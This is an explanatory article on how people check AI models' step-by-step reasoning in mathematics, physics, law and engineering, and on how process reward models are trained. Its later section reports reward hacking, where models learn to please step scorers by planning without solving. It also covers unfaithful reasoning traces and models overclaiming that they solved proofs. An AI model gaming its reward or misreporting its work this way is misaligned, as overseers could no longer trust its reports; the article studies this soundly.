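# Checking the reasoning behind AI answers in science, law and engineering

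## What does it mean to check an AI system's reasoning?

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text and answers a question by producing more text, one small piece (a *token*) at a time. Most current models write out some working before the answer, roughly as a student does on scratch paper. Checking a model's reasoning means judging that working, or the argument in its answer, as well as the conclusion. Mathematicians, auditors and appeal courts have long done the same with human arguments. AI produces far more arguments to check, and a flawed one can read just as well as a sound one.

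Checking the argument for an answer, as well as the answer itself, matters most when people will use the argument again. An engineer who accepts a correct load figure from a faulty derivation may apply the same derivation to the next beam.

### How a model writes out its reasoning

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides a model's work on a problem into three parts: the query, the reasoning trace and the answer. The query is the question the model receives, along with any accompanying documents. The reasoning trace, which many papers call the chain of thought, is the text the model writes before its answer. The model produces each token from all the text before it, so its answer can draw on whatever it has already worked out in the trace.

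In such a trace, the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail, according to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's equivalent guide for its GPT models, gives a length of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

Customers do not see this text. OpenAI hides the raw trace and offers a summary. Anthropic also withholds the trace and has a different model write the summary, and many Claude models return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for it. Anyone outside these companies who checks a commercial model's reasoning is therefore checking either a summary or an explanation in the answer itself. Researchers often ask the model for an explanation. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to solve physics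 problems and return their working as numbered steps with the final answer in a box. Readers can check every step of such an argument, although it may not match the hidden trace.

### What counts as a step

A step is one claim or operation in an argument that a checker can judge right or wrong given what came before it. Model output is not already divided into steps. The simplest programs split it at every sentence or blank line, but Lee and Hockenmaier point out that the size of the pieces then depends on the format of the text the model learned from. Some researchers have a language model split the output instead.

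Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, define a wrong step as one whose conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. Borderline cases are open to dispute. Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a plausible claim as false merely because its justification is incomplete, whereas *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counts omissions in a derivation as flaws. Dead ends are also hard to classify. Under the physics rules, a model that tries conservation of energy, finds that it does not help and moves on has made an error only if it misapplied the law. The checking instructions in *OPV* (2025), a work on long traces, are more forgiving and count a step that looks wrong as correct if the model later revises it accurately.

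People who follow the same rules often disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 93% of pairwise comparisons, and on whether the argument contained an error in 86%. They agreed on which step contained the first error in only 43%.

### How steps depend on one another

Checking a step in an argument rarely requires everything that precedes it. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that suffices to verify it. If any premise is missing, a checker cannot verify the step. Outside pure mathematics, premises also come from the question, documents and common knowledge.

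Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, use a short argument about a benefits claim to explain their method, which translates each step into formal logic. A document states that a child qualifies for benefits if the child is under 21 and lives with a parent. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. The argument, lightly reworded, has four steps:

1. Charlie's birth year is 2005, and he lives with his parent, Bob.
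2. Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023.
3. A child aged 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies.
4. Charlie therefore qualifies in 2023.

Step 1 restates facts from the question. Step 2 combines the birth year from step 1 with the common knowledge that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Step 3 relies only on the document, whose rule for everyone under 21 implies the narrower rule for those aged 18 or younger. It doesn't depend on the other steps, so it could have come first. Step 4 combines the living arrangement from step 1, the age from step 2 and the rule from step 3. A diagram of these dependencies would have one arrow from step 1 to step 2 and three arrows into step 4, one from each earlier step.

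The arrows split one long check into several short ones. Mukherjee and colleagues found that language models identified errors in mathematical word problems more accurately, by 6 to 16 percentage points, when they judged each step against its premises alone. The arrows also show which steps the conclusion doesn't depend on. A remark that Bob is a teacher would have no path to step 4, and Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, call such a step off-path. An error in an off-path step doesn't affect the conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues would still record it, because they mark the first false step whether or not it changes the answer.

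### A right answer with a wrong step

Suppose step 2 had given Charlie's age as "at most 15". The rest of the argument would be the same, and the conclusion would still be that Charlie qualifies, which is correct because an 18-year-old is under 21. But 2023 minus 2005 is 18, and nothing in the question or the document lowers the limit to 15.

Strictly, the age premise does not contradict the step, although Feng and colleagues, who raise this variant themselves, write that it does. Both statements would be true of a 12-year-old, who is at most 15 and also at most 18, so the premise only fails to support the lower figure. To show that the step is false, a checker needs the other half of the common knowledge about ages, that a person is at least as old as the difference in years minus one. Charlie is then 17 or 18 in 2023, and "at most 15" is wrong. Either verdict is enough to reject the step,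 but a reader told of a contradiction will look for two statements that conflict, while a reader told of missing support will look for a fact that nobody has supplied.

The answer is still correct only because the rule's age limit leaves enough margin for the error. If the benefit were for children under 16, the same wrong step would produce the wrong answer.

The number of errors in the altered argument also depends on the counting rule. Step 4 now follows validly from a false premise, and papers differ on whether to count it as an error. Yeadon and colleagues would record only step 2, the first false step. Mukherjee and colleagues would call step 2 a native error and step 4 an accumulation error, meaning a valid inference from a faulty premise, and would pass step 3. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, has a similar rule, under which a later step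 is incorrect if it uses an earlier error to reach a decision, but not if it only restates the error. Jia and colleagues regard the correctness of individual steps after an error as ill-defined, so they label the argument up to each point instead. They would mark it incorrect at every point from step 2 onwards, including at step 3, even though that step introduces no error. The same argument therefore has one, two or three errors depending on the rule, and error rates from papers with different rules are not comparable.

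Cases like Charlie's also occur unprompted. Yeadon and colleagues examined 154 physics solutions with correct final answers, and 24 of them contained a genuine reasoning error.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who reports that an AI system's reasoning "checks out" may mean that the answer is right, that each step follows from what came before, that the premises are true, or that the system used these steps to reach the answer. Confirming one of these does not confirm the others.

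The easiest question to settle is whether the answer is right, provided a trusted answer exists. This is final-answer checking, and the argument with "at most 15" passes it. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) notes that a program that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. The answer key can also be wrong. The physics problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing AI systems. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of its questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

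Step checking tests whether each step in an argument follows, and it doesn't require an answer key. Here, the original argument passes, but the altered one fails at step 2.

The original could still lead to a wrong answer if the birth year in the question were a typing error for 2000. Every step would follow, but Charlie would be too old to qualify. Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound when the premises are true as well. Lee and Hockenmaier make a related distinction between validity and groundedness, which is agreement with the question and the documents supplied. Their example is the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965, which is ungrounded if the query gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps have established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. A grounded step can still be false, because the document it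 agrees with may be out of date. This is a serious problem in legal work, where the rule in the file may no longer be the law.

The remaining question is whether a trace reports what led the model to its answer. A trace that does is called faithful. A model might instead recognise a familiar problem, settle on the answer and then write steps that are sound as an argument but played no part in reaching it. Liu and colleagues separately measure what logically supports a step and what the model relied on when it wrote the step. They found that a mismatch between the two had only a weak or inconsistent relation to whether the answer was correct, so a good record of correct answers is weak evidence of faithfulness. Many papers use "faithful" differently, for a text that is consistent with its sources and its own earlier steps, which is a matter of groundedness and validity.

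What to check depends on how the answer will be used. Someone who needs a single number once can often check only whether it is right. A court that must give reasons needs true premises and steps that follow, but it can adopt a good argument regardless of how the model produced it. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to use the written reasoning to predict what the model will do on the next case.

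### Verifiers and their two kinds of error

A verifier is a person, program or model that accepts or rejects an answer or a step. A formal checker, such as the proof assistant Lean, applies fixed rules to a proof written in a formal language. Other programs run code or repeat a calculation and compare the result with the expected one. A trained model reads the argument and returns a score or a written verdict. An expert reads the argument and decides whether to accept it.

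*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, adds physical experiment to these. It ranks verification signals, with formal proof at the top, executable tests and experiments below it, and human judgement and model opinion at the bottom. The ranking is a fair guide to how firm a verdict is, but a firm verdict can be narrow. For example, Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement but not, as Gupta and Joshi note, that the statement captures the problem someone wanted solved.

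Any verifier can accept a flawed argument (false acceptance) or reject a sound one (false rejection). Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, call the verifier under-critical in the first case and over-critical in the second. They also track cases where the verifier rejects a flawed solution but blames the wrong step, which a simple accept-or-reject score would count as correct.

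A verifier's true acceptance rate is the share of valid arguments it accepts, and its true rejection rate is the share of flawed arguments it rejects. Neither rate means much alone, since a verifier that accepts everything has a true acceptance rate of 100%. Papers therefore often combine the two. Yeadon and colleagues take the ordinary average, which gives that verifier 50%. Zhou and colleagues take the harmonic mean (twice the product of the two rates divided by their sum), which gives it zero.

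How far a user can trust a verifier's verdict also depends on how many of the arguments it checks are flawed. Suppose a verifier with a true acceptance rate of 90% and a true rejection rate of 80% checks 100 arguments, 10 of which are flawed. It accepts 81 valid arguments and 2 flawed ones, so about 2% of the arguments it accepts are flawed. It rejects 17, of which 9 are valid. On harder material, where half of the 100 arguments are flawed, the same verifier accepts 45 valid arguments and 10 flawed ones, so 18% of the arguments it accepts are flawed.

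A stricter checker usually misses fewer errors but rejects more sound reasoning. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) run their checker several times and accept a proof only if every run accepts it. Extra runs can only add objections, so they make both flawed and sound proofs more likely to be rejected.

The meaning of "positive" varies between papers, so readers who go to them directly need to check how each one uses the term. Zhou and colleagues and Barkallah and colleagues use opposite conventions, although both published in May 2026 and both test on Hard2Verify, a benchmark of AI-written solutions to competition mathematics.

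| Work | "Positive" means | A "false positive" is then |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | the solution is fully correct | a flawed solution that the verifier accepts |
| Gupta and Joshi | the verifier rewards the response | an incorrect response that earns the reward |
| Barkallah and colleagues | the proof contains an error | a sound proof that the verifier flags |
| Jia and colleagues | the argument so far contains an error | an argument wrongly marked as erroneous |
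| *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* | the final answer is correct | a correct answer with flawed reasoning |

A false positive rate of 10% would mean missed errors in the work of Zhou and colleagues, but false alarms in that of Barkallah and colleagues. The usage in the last row describes a model's response, but it fits if final-answer checking is treated as the verifier, because that check has accepted a flawed argument. Gupta and Joshi explicitly make the classification depend on the designer's goal, so accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not an error if the designer wanted only correct answers.

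## When is a correct final answer not enough?

People don't need the argument for an answer they can test directly. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable model to show that the 1939 Jacobian conjecture is false. He announced the result on X, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, and other people confirmed it the same day.

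The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another by means of polynomials, which are sums of terms such as 2x and 3x²y. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near a given point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two points in the same small neighbourhood to the same place. The conjecture was that the map then never does so at any distance, and that another polynomial map always undoes it. Fable's counterexample takes three numbers x, y and z and returns these three:

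- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Routine algebra gives a determinant of −2 at every point. Yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. The map can't be reversed, because (−1/4, 0, 0) could have come from any of the three points.

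The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". By his rough count, about 1,300 equations have to hold at once for the determinant to be constant, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the map. Whether the map works doesn't depend on how Fable found it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle and extended it to every higher dimension. They make no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open.

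Plausibility would have been a poor guide. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, the mathematical consultant John Cook (2026) says he asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, a couple of days after it was announced. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample.

The map and its three points are a certificate, which lets a person confirm a result with far less effort than it took to find. Cook's *Automation and Validation* mentions certificates for optimisation, equations and prime numbers. For example, a person can confirm a solution to an equation by substituting it back in. A consistency check is weaker, because a correct result must pass it but a wrong one may also pass. An accountant can check that the inputs to a set of transactions equal the outputs, but the books still balance if a clerk pays each of two suppliers the amount owed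 to the other.

### Where no quick test exists

A proof has no result separate from its steps. By early 2025, leading models matched top human contestants on the AIME, an American competition that marks only numerical answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experts graded every solution out of seven points. The best model earned 30% of the points, and seven of the eleven earned less than 5%, yet the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Often they had noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted without proof that it held in general, which can be enough to find a correct number. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, so these scores do not show what current models can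 do.

Legal opinions also lack an answer key. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested AI systems on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, including a written judgment. The judgments looked formally correct at first, even to the jury, but on a closer reading none was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions.

Engineers can test a design against its specification, and *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) uses scripts that automatically pass or fail each design. But a script checks only the conditions someone specified, and a part that passes today may crack from metal fatigue in ten years. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about fatigue life from their physics study because the answer depended on whether the limit was assumed to be one million or ten million load cycles, both of which are standard choices. An engineer who saw only the final figure could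 not tell which limit had been used.

People may also reuse the intermediate results of an analysis. If a heat calculation overstates one contribution and understates another by the same amount, the total is right, but a colleague who reuses either figure will be working with a wrong number.

### How often a right answer hides wrong reasoning

Several groups have measured how often AI models reach correct answers through unsound reasoning, mostly in mathematics. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had graduate students with competition experience read solutions by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems. The models gave 117 right answers, 58 of them with sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they gave 13 right answers, none with sound reasoning.

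*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap between correct answers and valid proofs for the best model. Judges who had competed at or near International Olympiad level read the proofs behind correct answers to recent competition problems. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar scores on answers alone, but o3's score fell far more when the proof also had to be valid.

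In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call solution hacking, in which a model searches, guesses or recalls a formula at the step the problem is meant to test. Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, and the researchers used these labels to calibrate a panel of three AI judges, which then examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models in mathematics, physics and chemistry. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers three small open models and relies entirely on an automatic score.

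| Work | Who judged | What counted as a flaw | Share of right answers with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | graduate students | any unsound step | 50% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | olympiad-level judges | no valid proof | about 8% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) to almost 30% (o3) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | physicists and AI models, with the lead author settling disputes | any false step | 16% |
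| Ren and colleagues | panel of AI judges | a shortcut at the essential step | 8% to 44%, depending on the model |
| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | automatic score | a score below 0.8 | 50% to 69%, depending on the model |

The spread comes partly from how a flaw is defined. Guo and colleagues count an unjustified leap as a flaw, but Yeadon and colleagues don't always. The difficulty of the problems also contributes. Ren and colleagues' panel flagged 2% of all solutions to textbook problems, 28% at competition level and 37% on Humanity's Last Exam. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts than older ones, but Claude Opus 4.8 took more than Claude Opus 4.7.

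Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found and wrongly flagged only 17% of clean solutions. But if fewer than about 30% of solutions contain a shortcut, those error rates produce more false alarms than misses, and the reported rates are too high. The false-alarm rate must be lower on textbook problems, because the panel flagged almost nothing there, but nobody has shown that it is low enough on other problems to make the reported rates lower bounds.

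A count of flaws is also a poor measure of how serious they are. Of the 24 flawed physics solutions with right answers, eight had errors that the model repaired or made while exploring an approach, seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the result. Only two had no valid argument for the answer. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a panel of models review another model's competition solutions and found a similar pattern. Solutions with right answers averaged about one defect each but only 0.17 fatal defects, compared with 2.31 fatal defects for solutions with wrong answers.

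### Why the flaw might matter anyway

A right answer may be luck, and how often it is depends largely on the question format. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions in a test and guesses the rest. With four options per question, it scores 70%, and one in seven of its right answers is a guess. With true-or-false questions, it scores 80%, and one in four is a guess. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports models that correctly chose "true" or "false" before producing faulty reasoning. Luck was rare in the physics study, which used only questions with exact answers. In one of the two lucky cases, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a mute is fixed to the bridge. The model correctly answered that it falls, but gave as the reason that the amplitude, a different quantity, decreases. The frequency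 falls because the mute adds mass.

A faulty method may also fail on the next case. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, give the example of two arithmetic errors that cancel out until a slight change to the problem exposes them. In law, *LegalScope* (2026) compares models' work on exam questions and real cases, and it found that some fluent answers to real cases relied on a rule that was too broad or lacked a condition. Such a rule gives the right result until it is applied to a case that the missing condition would have excluded.

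The direct evidence for this argument is weaker than its logic. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding an irrelevant passage to questions from a graduate economics exam lowered accuracy across 38 models from 62% to 49%, while the explanations kept their usual form. Success on one version of a question is therefore weak evidence of success on another. But the experiment does not show that the models with flawed steps on the original questions were the ones that failed on the altered versions.

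Repairing an argument requires finding the error, and comparing the final answer with a key shows only that there is an error, not where it is. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight AI checkers the correct answer, the average of their true acceptance and true rejection rates rose from 64% to 80%. But the checkers identified the exact first false step in only 38% of flawed solutions, up from 26% without the answer. A user could instead ask the model to start again, but this works only if its errors vary. In the 2025 olympiad test, each model often repeated the same wrong strategy on every attempt.

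The fault may also lie in the grading program or the question. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates these two causes from model errors. Only someone who reads the working and the question can tell where the fault lies.

Professionals often have to give reasons for their conclusions, and a wrong reason is a defect in the work even if the conclusion is right. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, tested four models on 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar exam and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Depending on the model, 33% to 63% of civil-law responses and 24% to 42% of criminal-law responses chose the right option without citing the governing provision. Some of these responses cited nothing, the strict matching program may have rejected relevant alternatives, and none of the models was a leading one. Still, when Liao told the models that they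 could leave out an article number they were unsure of, three of the four almost stopped citing articles on the civil-law questions, and their accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the citations had contributed little to the choice of answer, so a lawyer who copied one into a brief would be relying on an untested reason.

### The case against checking steps

Most of these arguments are much weaker when a user can test outcomes easily and often. If the user tests every answer, a correct answer reached by luck is as useful as any other correct answer, and the test will catch a flawed method when it fails on a later case. The user also doesn't need to find the error if it is easy to try again. If the test is conclusive and each independent attempt has a 90% chance of being right, a correct answer takes about 1.1 attempts on average. A step checker would add work and could only reject answers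 that the test had already confirmed.

In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality and multiplied candidates until one set matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves that the answer is correct. The solution may deserve no credit in an exam, but someone who needed the six primes would have no reason to reject it.

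Step checkers also reject sound work. Suppose 100 answers are correct and 20 of them came from shortcuts. At its measured error rates, the panel would flag about 12 of the shortcuts and 14 of the 80 properly derived answers, so more than half of its rejections would be mistakes. Discouraging shortcuts in advance also loses sound answers. When Ren and colleagues told models to solve problems rigorously or decline, correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3% under the strictest instructions. Properly derived correct answers fell from 34.7% to 31.3%, so about two-fifths of the lost answers had been sound.

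A checker that insists on a recognisable derivation is especially likely to reject a correct result if the method is unusual. The Jacobian counterexample looked like what Tao called a "massive miracle" until mathematicians explained it. In the construction he describes, the map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic with three different linear factors splits into such a pair in three ways, so the map sends three points to the same point. Before this explanation existed, such a checker would have rejected the counterexample even though it was correct.

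Better rules can reduce this harm. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark built on theoretical physics research, accepts any valid derivation and does not penalize errors that the model explicitly corrects. Ren and colleagues likewise do not count a method as a hack merely because it differs from the reference solution. Neither rule removes the extra work of checking the reasoning, which is justified only if it catches faults that the outcome test would miss.

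The objection is therefore as strong as the available test. It is decisive for the six primes, weaker for a design that passes a simulation but must last thirty years, and does not apply to a legal opinion. Many tasks fall in between, and for these the two kinds of check can be combined. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses a program to check the final answer, the displayed arithmetic and the intermediate quantities, and sends an AI judge only the quantities the program cannot match.

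## How are models trained to check reasoning step by step?

A model learns to check reasoning from arguments in which every step is labeled right or wrong. Researchers call a model trained to score steps this way a process reward model. The training is routine, but the labels are hard to get because someone or something must first judge each step correctly. So far the labels have come from people, final answers, other models and a proof assistant. The model also learns the mistakes in its labels, so their source affects which errors it will miss.

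### Labels from people

Rewarding a model only for its final answers (outcome supervision) is much cheaper than giving it feedback on each step (process supervision). Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version of their model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and learned from those that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each version then answered the test questions by majority vote over 96 attempts.

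The two models gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% of the time under outcome supervision and 22.3% under process supervision. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with right answers, 19.8% contained a wrong step under outcome supervision, compared with 11.4% under process supervision. But the raters often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters saw it, the shares fall to 7.9% and 4.8%, a difference of about six of the 200 solutions they read for each model. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model must work out how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model correctly answered 12, but reached that answer by stating that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day".

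Uesato and colleagues also trained models to score solutions. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. When a scorer trained on these labels chose among the imitating model's 96 attempts, the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 11.4% to 3.5%. But a scorer trained only on final answers did almost as well, at 4.4%. Its predictions for individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, where wrong steps more often lead to outcomes that people rate highly.

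On this evidence, step labels were hardly worth collecting. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested them again at OpenAI with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (the competition-style MATH collection) and far more labels. Labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and almost always stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, since one might have biased them towards its method. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current scorer, because it must have misjudged at least one step in each. They estimate that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

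The scorer gives each step a probability of being correct and multiplies these to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 98% each give 82%, and if one of them drops to 30%, the product falls to 25%. Choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, this method reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority vote. The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so these results don't isolate the effect of training on steps. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the large scorer supplied the labels and the training solutions were identical. Process supervision gave better results than training on final answers at every amount of data.

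All of these scores count right final answers, so they show that step labels help a scorer find right answers. They don't measure how often the scorer accepts a right answer supported by a bad argument.

### Labels from final answers

Human labels on this scale are too expensive for most groups, and they cover only one model's mistakes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a second model, the completer. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it, had the completer finish the problem N times, and compared the results with the known answer. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the answer. The hard label is "correct" if at least one does. If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is "correct".

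Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions without annotators, using eight continuations per step and hard labels. When the resulting scorer chose among 256 solutions by the open model LLaMA2-70B, it picked a right answer for 44.5% of MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for a scorer trained on final answers and 39.4% for majority vote. It also did better than a scorer trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their larger dataset and to the difference between GPT-4's solutions and those of the open models.

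These labels measure whether the completer can still reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is right. If the benefits argument wrongly gives Charlie's age as "at most 15", nearly every continuation will still correctly conclude that he qualifies, so the wrong step is labeled "correct". The opposite mistake occurs on hard problems, where a valid step can be labeled incorrect because the completer rarely reaches the right answer from it.

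Suppose one continuation in ten reaches the answer. The step could be a mistake that the completer sometimes repairs, or a valid step in a problem that it rarely solves. In both cases, the hard label is "correct" 57% of the time with eight continuations and 81% with 16, so sampling more continuations does not distinguish them. The soft label does not distinguish them either, because it is about 0.1 for both.

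Wang and colleagues compared their labels with human judgements of 160 steps. The hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more, because more wrong steps passed by chance. The 86% is probably an overestimate, because the steps came from GSM8K's training problems, which the completer had also trained on. A completer that had not seen the questions gave markedly worse labels. In *Athena* (2025), a weak completer's labels were right 78.2% of the time and a strong completer's 83.4%. Keeping only the labels on which the two agreed raised accuracy to 94.1%, but this discarded the steps on which they disagreed, which are probably harder to judge.

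The labels are also noisy. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, measured how a model's chance of success changes from one step to the next. With 16 continuations on each side of a step, they could distinguish only 2.3% to 24.0% of these changes from random variation, depending on the model and the problems. In one solution, the chance of success fell from 89% to 19%, yet no single step showed a detectable drop. The average change per step in that solution was about 5 percentage points, and reliably detecting a change of that size takes roughly 1,600 continuations on each side. Xiong and colleagues therefore label the first step at which the chance of success has clearly fallen since the start, and leave uncertain steps unlabelled.

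None of these methods can produce labels for proofs, because the statement to be proved is known from the start and every continuation can end with it whether or not the argument holds. Telling good continuations from bad ones would require the verifier that the labels are meant to train.

### How a model learns to please a step scorer

A scorer can choose among finished solutions or supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The second use requires a much more reliable scorer, because training pushes the model toward whatever raises its score. If the scorer gives high scores to certain faulty solutions, the model will tend to produce more of them, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

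The Chinese company DeepSeek gave it as a reason to avoid learned scorers for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned mathematics, coding and logic through rewards set by fixed rules. These rules compared its final answer with the known one or ran its code on tests, and also rewarded the required format. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt was scored by how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the group average. If four of the 16 are right, each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every part of a right attempt receives the same credit, including any wrong steps. Even so, the first version's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

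Besides reward hacking, the DeepSeek researchers cite the resources needed to retrain a scorer as the model improves. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, adds two reasons from the DeepSeek team's account of its failed attempts. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. R1's success showed that a model could learn to solve hard problems without step labels, but it did not show, and was not meant to show, that those labels were useless for checking.

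Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied how models exploit step-by-step scorers. They trained a scorer on PRM800K and used it to reward small open models. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Suppose a response opens with three planning remarks, which score 0.9 each because they contain nothing wrong, followed by three solution steps that score 0.5, −0.8 and −0.6. The first remark is credited with the total, 1.8, while the first solution step gets −0.9. Training therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely. In the experiments, some models learned to write about how they would approach a problem without solving it. Others reduced their responses to a single step or to none.

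Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with the minimum. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst score, here −0.8, and later steps get nothing. Planning that leads to an error therefore loses credit too, and extra remarks earn no more credit. Training with sums collapsed almost at once, whereas training with the minimum matched the performance of training with final-answer rewards in about 30% as many training steps. But a response containing only the three planning remarks would still have a minimum of 0.9, and only checking the answer would show that it doesn't solve the problem. Their best model was also trained with final-answer rewards on about a tenth of the problems.

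Other researchers have tried to keep updating the scorer during training or to remove it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, describes a method called PRIME, which updates its step scorer using only final answers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces learned scores with fixed programs that check each operation against its declared type. These programs have no learned blind spots, but they test only what the declaration covers. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using step scores as the main reward, since higher scores may not mean better reasoning.

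### Verifiers that write out their criticism

Step scorers also did poorly on harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models that write a critique of each step. In Xiong and colleagues' tests on recent contest problems, an existing step scorer chose among eight solutions by the open model Qwen3-14B and was right 54.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for a single attempt and 62.4% for majority vote.

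A verifier that writes out its analysis can work through a calculation before it gives a verdict, and a reader can check its objections. The verifier can also learn from verdicts on whole solutions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a verifier only for judging the outcome correctly, on the theory that a verifier will judge outcomes better if it checks the steps properly. This theory holds only if the outcome depends on the steps being valid. The reward gives the verifier no reason to object to a wrong step that leads to a right answer, as in Charlie's case.

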